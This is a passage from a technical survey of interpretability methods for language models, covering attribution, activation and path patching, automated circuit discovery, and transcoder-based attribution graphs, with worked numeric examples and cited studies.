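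Later components can also cancel what an earlier component wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer remove about 90% of what one head in the first layer wrote. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct attribution gave the early head a score favouring "bottom" over "top". When the researchers gave that head inputs from unrelated texts, its score stayed the same, so it did not depend on the prompt. The scores still sum correctly because the later heads' scores have the opposite sign, but these scores reflect a vector being written and erased rather than reasons for the answer. The finding concerns one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching.

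The normalisation causes a further error, because the ledger holds the divisor constant. Let *h* be the final vector, *h′* the final vector after some change, and $\Delta h = h - h'$. Chlenski and colleagues split the resulting difference between the normalised vectors into two terms:

$$\Delta z = \frac{\Delta h}{f(h)} + h'\,\frac{f(h') - f(h)}{f(h)\,f(h')}$$

Only the first term corresponds to the ledger. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 and a component's entry is zero because its output is at right angles to the direction separating the two tokens. If deleting that output makes the divisor 10% smaller, the logit difference still rises to about 3.9. Chlenski and colleagues found that the second term was small when they removed sentences from prompts.

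How far attributions differ from the effects of interventions depends on the model and the task. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove that if this difference is below some bound, the summed attributions of a set of heads predict the effect of removing the set to within the same bound. But the additive structure of the residual stream doesn't guarantee that the bound is small, so they use attribution only to shortlist heads. They studied how the balance of two symbols in a prompt shifts the model's preference between two answers. In Pythia-410M, they shortlisted 192 of the 384 heads by attribution, then used interventions to choose final sets of 1 to 12. Removing these sets eliminated 66 to 92% of the shift in preference.

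### Following the largest edges back

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) includes indirect effects by tracing backwards from the final vector, one block at a time. Each node in its graph is the vector at one token position after an attention block or an MLP, and equals the sum of the vectors on its incoming edges. A node after an MLP has two incoming edges, one for the MLP's output and one for the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. A node after an attention block has the residual edge plus one edge for every combination of head and source token.

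An edge's importance depends on how close its vector $z_j$ is to the sum *y*:

$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the norm given by the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, let *y* = (4, 2) be the sum of (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The norm of *y* is 6. Removing the first vector leaves (1, 1), which has norm 2, so *p* is 6 − 2 = 4. Removing the second leaves (2, 1), which has norm 3, so *p* is 6 − 3 = 3. Removing the third leaves (5, 2), which has a larger norm than *y*, so *p* is 0. Dividing each *p* by their total, 7, gives importances of 4/7, 3/7 and 0.

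The algorithm starts at the final vector, keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.01 to 0.04 in the paper's experiments), and repeats this at the nodes those edges come from. It computes all the importance values from one forward pass. Processing 50 prompts took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

The scores measure how much a vector adds to the next vector, not how much it adds to a particular logit. A component that mainly suppresses something can therefore score zero, as the third vector does in the example, and components that are active on almost any text appear in every graph. Ferrando and Voita tested GPT-2 small on sentences that name two people, say that one gave something to the other, and stop before the recipient's name, which the model has to supply. The routes consisted largely of heads that earlier patching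 work had identified. They also included several heads that appeared on nearly every prompt, but these disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names.

The method doesn't need such comparison prompts, so it works on any text. In Llama 2 7B, attention heads that draw mainly on the previous token were by far the most important heads in most of their layers. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important for ordinary web text.

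### How much of the graph does a prediction need?

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, adapted information flow routes to measure how many edges a model needs to reproduce its own prediction. For an input of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges, and more than 99% of them are attention edges. Their method, s-Trace, selects a subgraph with a fixed number of edges *s* by greedy best-first search:

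1. Run the model once. Score each edge by the size of its vector, $\lVert z_j \rVert_1$, divided by the total size of all vectors entering the same node.
2. Start at the final vector, with its incoming edges as the candidates.
3. Add the candidate with the highest score. If it comes from a node that is not yet in the subgraph, that node's incoming edges become candidates too.
4. Repeat step 3 until the subgraph has *s* edges.

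Plain size gave lower errors than the proximity score that Ferrando and Voita use.

To test a trace, the researchers ran the model again with all other edges set to zero and compared the resulting distribution $\hat P$ with the full model's distribution *P*. They used the total variation distance:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \big| P(v) - \hat P(v) \big|$$

This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the full model gives "Austin" 0.8 and "Sacramento" 0.2, and the trace gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2.

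The study covered ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from seven families: two each from OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and one each from Llama 3.1, Mistral, DeepSeek LLM and Phi-4. The researchers extracted traces of 26 sizes for each of 5,000 sequences from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The sequences averaged 40 words. As a baseline, they selected edges at random but took residual and MLP edges first, because a purely random selection would be almost all attention edges. The s-Trace subgraphs beat this baseline at every size.

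The error fell steeply as the trace grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, and slowly after that. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token. At 1%, the trace recovered 40 to 60% of the probability mass, and getting beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many edges.

Kervadec and colleagues call the subgraph at 0.1% the minimal core. About 80% of its edges come from the early and early-middle layers, and only about half are attention edges. Larger traces add more attention edges and more of the later layers. The core is fairly stable across inputs. For two random inputs, about half of the components that appear in either core appear in both.

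This is encouraging for the search for small circuits, but 0.1% of five million edges is still 5,000, far too many for a person to read. A smaller subgraph may be enough, since a greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one. Setting edges to zero may also exaggerate the error by putting the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Another test supports the selection. When the researchers instead removed the trace's own MLP and attention edges, the prediction broke down once the trace exceeded about 0.01% of the graph. These tests take up most of the running time. For 100 inputs to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, finding the traces took 3 hours and testing them took 32.

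The researchers also tested whether the same inputs need more computation in different models. For each input, they measured the area under the curve of error against trace size, which is large if the error stays high until the trace is large. The rank correlation of this area between two models ranged from 0.26 to 0.71, with a mean of 0.52. I would call the average correlation moderate, though Kervadec and colleagues describe the patterns as "strikingly similar".

 

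Some of the agreement probably comes from simple properties of the text. Inputs needed less computation when the most likely next token was common (correlations of −0.22 to −0.45 with its frequency), and slightly more when the model's prediction was uncertain (0.04 to 0.37). The measure is also ambiguous, because the paper describes a logarithmic scale for trace size but its formula uses the plain size. That formula would give most of the weight to traces with more than a tenth of the edges and very little to the core.

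### Answers many tokens long

The methods described so far explain a single token. When a model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, the answer depends most directly on that reasoning. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Qwen3-8B with an existing attribution method. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%. Although the attribution isn't wrong, it does little to show which part of the problem statement mattered.

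Their method, FlashTrace, applies attribution repeatedly. The first pass divides credit for the answer among all earlier tokens. The second pass divides credit for the reasoning tokens, weighted by their first-pass scores, among the tokens before them. If the first pass assigns 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, a prompt token's final score is its first-pass score plus 0.9 times its second-pass score. Further passes are possible, but Pan and colleagues found one repetition sufficient.

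FlashTrace applies the proximity score from information flow routes to the sum of the vectors in a span, so one pass covers the whole span. It took under 20 seconds on a 5,000-token span, compared with more than 38 minutes for information flow routes. On tasks that require following chains of variable assignments, it recovered 51 to 76% of the relevant tokens, compared with 14 to 25% for information flow routes. Pan and colleagues note that the score measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not a direct causal effect.

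It is also possible to add up all paths at once. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a matrix *A* whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of generated token *i* that a base attribution method assigns to earlier token *j*. Influence through one intermediate token is then $A^2$, through two $A^3$, and so on, and the total is

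$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because every step goes back at least one token. Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero because signs would otherwise flip along the paths. The result therefore omits evidence against an answer.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum for models that process images. In one example, the crucial evidence was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked that part of the image 164th of 176, following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and summing over all paths ranked it 2nd.

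*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of each token's contribution. It replaces the chosen prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, holds the response fixed, and measures the change in the response's log-probability. A backward pass then divides this change among the tokens, using the average slope between the two runs instead of the derivative. For example, suppose a function squares its input, which is 3 in the original run and 1 in the run with replaced tokens. The output changes by 8. The derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts a change of 12, but the average slope is 4, which gives the correct change.

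The contributions therefore add up to the measured change, but the individual shares depend on the convention that when two quantities change together, such as an attention weight and the vector it multiplies, the method splits their joint effect equally. On Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues deleted prompt tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the response's probability fell. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace did best on the other three, which all involved looking up several keys. Because the response stays fixed, the scores don't show whether the model would have generated a different response without those tokens.

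Conversations that involve tool calls raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single attribution pass identifies the preceding tool result, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. Tang and colleagues repeat the attribution for each turn it identifies, and trace each tool result to the call that produced it. This identifies the health reason the customer gave and the user ID the assistant used to look up the booking. Across four open-weight models, the repeated procedure found 82 to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11 to 38% for a single pass.

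The procedure needs only a transcript, so Tang and colleagues could also apply it to conversations from the closed model GPT-4.1, using an open model to compute the attributions. These attributions show where the information in an answer could have come from, but not which tokens GPT-4.1 relied on.

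## How do researchers test which components cause an output?

The standard method is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another prompt. This shows what the model would have done if a component had produced something different, which attribution scores can't show because they come from ordinary runs.

### Activation patching step by step

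For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can measure the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The figures below are invented.

1. Write a second prompt that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. Here, "Oakland" replaces "Dallas".
2. Run the model on both prompts and store the internal values. The logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −1.5 on the changed one.
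3. Run the changed prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with its stored value from the clean run. The later layers compute their outputs from this new value as usual.
4. Measure the logit difference again. Suppose it is now 2.0.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

The usual score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closes:

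$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{changed}}{\text{clean} - \text{changed}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.5)}{3.5 - (-1.5)} = 0.7$$

So this head's output restores 70% of the preference for "Austin". Unlike an entry in the ledger, the score includes everything that later components do with the head's output, so the scores of different components don't have to add up to 100%. For example, if the head works entirely through one later MLP, the head and the MLP can both score 70%.

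The changed prompt determines what the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Swapping in values from a prompt about the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while using values from an Italian translation finds components that represent the language. Neither swap would find a component that behaves the same way on the original and changed prompts, even if the model needs it to answer.

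Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference as the main measure. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a swap that merely damages the model tends to pull the difference towards zero. In the Dallas example, a move from −1.5 to 0 would count as 30% recovered, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

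### Why the two directions can disagree

Researchers can also do the reverse and put values from the changed prompt into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and call the procedure above denoising. Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is enough to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the answer depends on that value.

Suppose heads A and B both carry information about Dallas to the last token. The table shows how the result of patching head A alone depends on whether later layers need one of the heads or both.

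| Experiment | Either head is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value of A in the changed run | 3.5 (all recovered) | −1.5 (nothing recovered) |
| Changed value of A in the clean run | 3.5 (nothing lost) | −1.5 (all lost) |

If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output, noising them one at a time makes both look unimportant, while denoising them one at a time shows that both matter. If the model needs both heads, noising either one disrupts the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

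Redundancy in real models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed, so about 30% of the effect remained visible.

Denoising can also make a circuit look shorter than it is. In a hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean value brings back "Prize" even though the head's output is still wrong, because that value already includes the head's effect from the clean run.

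### Zero, mean and swapped values

Ablation switches a component off instead of giving it the value from a particular prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 4 on most text and rises to 5 when Texas is relevant. Setting it to zero removes the signal about Texas but also removes the constant 4, which later layers may rely on. Setting it to its average removes only the signal. Swapping in its value from the Oakland prompt, perhaps 4.1, has nearly the same effect and uses a value the neuron actually takes on a similar text.

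*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search algorithm ACDC, favors swapped values because zeros and averages can put the model into states too far from those it normally reaches. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend swaps in most situations. But ablation doesn't require a matching prompt, and it can detect components whose output is the same on both prompts.

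An average also depends on the texts that go into it. If every text repeats a name, the average keeps the information that some name is repeated. To remove that information, researchers have to average over texts without repeated names.

### Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

In one of the best-known early uses of patching, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model recalls facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly. For example, the model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

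The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then ran the model with the same noise but restored one residual-stream vector at a time to its value from the run without noise.

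Restoring vectors near the end of the network at the last token had a strong effect, as one would expect just before the output. Surprisingly, restoring vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had a strong effect. At layer 15, this raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

To see what produced this effect, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. In another test, they restored an early vector but kept the later MLP outputs at that token noisy, and most of the benefit disappeared. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the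 model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last token.

The traces looked similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although the effects peaked at different layers. Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For example, the important token in "Windows Media Player" was "Windows", not the last word of the name.

The evidence for MLPs at the end of the subject is fairly strong, but it is weak for any particular layer because it comes from testing ten layers at a time. The method is also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still find the correct answer. Meng and colleagues also changed single facts by editing one middle-layer MLP, and took their success as support for their account. In later experiments on GPT-J,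 however, the strength of a layer's causal-tracing effect didn't predict how well an edit at that layer worked, which weakens this argument.

### The indirect-object circuit and path patching

Causal tracing finds important places in a model but not the connections between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for both in one behaviour of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

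Ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes what one component passes to a chosen target and nothing else. To test how head *h* affects head *r*:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the values.
2. Run the original sentence again with *h* set to its value from the three-name version. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change can reach *r* only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Record the input that *r* now receives.
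3. Run the original sentence once more with that input to *r*. Compute everything after *r* normally, and measure the logit difference.

The target can also be the logits, or only the part of a head's input that determines where the head attends. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, notes that later researchers extended the method to any number of paths.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in the late layers had a large positive effect on the logit difference. At the last token, these "name mover" heads attended mostly to "Mary" and copied the name to the output. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

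To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", the researchers next applied path patching to their queries. This identified four heads in the eighth and ninth layers that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These four heads depend on earlier heads that are active at the second "John". Some of the earlier heads attend to the first "John" and others to the token after it, and both kinds supply the position of the repeated name. Overall, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and writes the other.

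When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began to copy the name. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. This is a real example of the redundancy problem in the table. Noising or ablating the name movers would have made them seem almost irrelevant, but path patching measured their direct effect, which the backup heads couldn't mask.

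The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues set all other heads to their averages over three-name sentences and found that the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. They also looked for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Sets chosen at random or by class revealed little, but a targeted search found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, so the circuit is missing something that the model can use. The circuit also covers only attention, because the researchers left the MLPs intact. The model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

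One prediction based on the circuit was correct. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name above the correct one in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% without it. Adding a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

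### Searching edge by edge

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) automates the repeated patching. It treats the model as a graph of components and starts at the output. For each edge into the current node, it runs the model with the edge's value replaced by the one from a changed prompt. If the output changes by less than a set tolerance, ACDC deletes the edge. It then moves to earlier nodes and repeats the test. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the usual measure of the output change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the entire output distributions, and ACDC rediscovered the indirect-object circuit this way.

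The divergence between entire output distributions counts changes in either direction. The logit difference rises when a search deletes components that lower the correct answer's logit, so an incomplete circuit can score well. However, the divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the task.

ACDC needs one forward pass per candidate edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between components if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, and it would have more if token positions did too. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so ACDC quickly becomes impractical for larger models.

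### Estimating every swap at once

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the gradient. Let *M* be the logit difference, *a* a component's activation on the clean prompt and *a′* its activation on the changed one. The estimated loss from putting *a′* into the clean run is

$$\text{score} = (a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the changed one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated loss is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every internal value at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the whole model.

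The same idea works for edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge and prune those with the lowest scores. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula for an edge from component *u* to component *v*:

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

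Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the two prompts, and $x_v$ is the input to *v*. That input is a sum of earlier outputs, so swapping one of *u*'s outputs for the other shifts the sum by exactly the difference between them. The score is a fast estimate of the effect of patching that single edge. Syed and colleagues found that, on average across their tasks, it recovered known circuits better than ACDC or the other automated methods of the time.

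A gradient at one point can badly misrepresent a large change. Suppose the output rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the changed one, the gradient at 3 is zero, and so is the score, even though the swap would lower the output by 1. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over *m* points between the changed and the clean prompt:

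$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v} \right|_{\text{point } k}$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first third of the path and 0 along the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by the difference of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the path as running between the two inputs, so each point gives gradients for all components together. The method takes *m* backward passes instead of one.

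Relevance patching, or RelP, uses a single backward pass but changes how the gradient travels through the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the score as

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

where *v*(*x*) and *v*(*x′*) are a unit's values on the two prompts. The replacement model gives the same output as the original on the clean prompt, but its nonlinear steps are linear in the backward pass. The rules are those of the R-lens for normalisation, the MLP's nonlinear function and products of two vectors. In addition, Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights constant.

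In the flat example, RelP treats the output of 1 as the activation of 3 multiplied by a fixed factor of 1/3, so it also gives the correct effect of 1. But this version of RelP holds attention constant, so it doesn't count a component's effect on where later heads attend. It would miss most of the effect of the four heads that steer the name movers away from "John", because they work mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

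| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | one forward pass per component, after the stored runs |
| ACDC | one forward pass per candidate edge |
| Attribution patching | two forward passes, one backward pass |
| EAP-IG | *m* backward passes, with forward passes to match |
| RelP | two forward passes, one backward pass |

EAP-IG and RelP can select quite different components for the same task, so a circuit from either one still needs testing by intervention.

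### Where the linear estimate fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with actual swaps in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They write the true effect of changing an activation by δ as a series:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes, so the second term is large when the model's response to the swap is strongly curved.

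Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched neuron, not from the neuron's own nonlinear function. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the neuron's function made the estimates much worse.

They calculated the second term directly, which takes one more backward pass. They also tried dividing the swap into five smaller steps with a correction at each. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The error is the average for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

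| Task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on the first two tasks but hardly at all on facts, and the other models show the same weakness. On Gemma-2-2B, averaging the gradient over ten points along each head's own path did no better than the five-step correction and left an error of about 41%. With enough points, that average should equal the true effect, so either the output changes too abruptly for ten points to capture or the error has another source. A single correction can also overshoot. For indirect objects in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%.

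Errors of this size can change which components end up in a circuit. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect the repeated name had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang suggest using the ratio of the second term to the first as a warning sign. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio is therefore useful for deciding which components to patch properly, but a high value doesn't mean an estimate is wrong.

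### Does one task have one circuit?

Most circuit searches average their scores over many prompts, which assumes the model handles them all the same way. In February 2026, Franco, Rohr and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass, without running an altered version of the prompt.

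ACC++ identifies why a head attends from one token to another. Before the softmax, the attention score is a product of the two tokens' residual vectors and a matrix specific to the head. Each residual vector is a sum of earlier components' outputs, and a singular value decomposition splits the matrix into pairs of directions. The score is therefore a sum of terms, each belonging to one earlier component and one pair of directions. ACC++ removes the most influential terms one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed terms, which Franco and colleagues call signals, become edges in the circuit. ACC++ then repeats this process for the heads that produced the signals.

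Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups according to the prompt's wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share many heads, including one name mover that receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A search that averages over both orders would find the name mover but would mix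 the two sets of signals that direct it.

Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had labels that passed a statistical test, but the grouping doesn't depend on the labels. A more serious limitation is that ACC++ tests whether signals cause a head's attention, not whether the circuit reproduces the answer. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, so it could miss differences between prompts that arise inside the MLP.

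How much circuits vary also depends on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of units by score. They then measured the share of each circuit's units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, the median share was 89% when the units were attention heads and MLPs, but only 4% when they were individual neurons. The 89% figure is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, because many of the same MLPs also appeared in the circuits for unrelated tasks.

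## How are attribution graphs built from learned features?

Attribution graphs are built from features because whole components take part in too many unrelated tasks and single neurons are often hard to interpret. A second network learns the features from the model's activations.

### What the second network learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation *x*, computes a long list of feature activations *f*, and rebuilds *x* from them:

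$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so each activation becomes a sum of a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

An SAE describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. Suppose one SAE finds a "Dallas" feature before an MLP and another finds a "Texas" feature after it. The MLP between them has thousands of neurons that each apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" depends on what else is active.

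A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. It can therefore replace the MLP's nonlinear step, which leaves a much simpler path between one transcoder's features and the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs. The effect of one feature on another splits into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that is the same for every prompt. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

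The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used to build attribution graphs at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ the true MLP output and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the CLT's prediction of it:

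$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

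Here $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ concatenates all the vectors that feature *i* writes, and λ and *c* are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Because each activation is multiplied by the size of the written vectors, training can't lower the penalty by making activations smaller and the vectors larger.

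CLT features can write to many layers, which shortens the graphs because models often strengthen the same information over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders at each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, while the CLT put them all in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also contained "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced each other. If the original model also works this way, the CLT graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the model's computation.

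### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the figures for the largest ones.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active features per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

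A replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors build up through the layers because an error at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

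### Building a graph for one prompt

A replacement model that outputs a different token from the original model half the time can't explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt and build the graph from the corrected version, which they call a local replacement model.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store its MLP outputs, its attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation.
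2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT. At each layer and position, subtract the CLT's prediction from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant "error" vector. The model's output now matches the original exactly.
3. Freeze the attention weights and divisors at their stored values. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds.
4. Create a node for each active feature at each position, each prompt token, each error vector and each likely output token.
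5. Compute the edges between the nodes.
6. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

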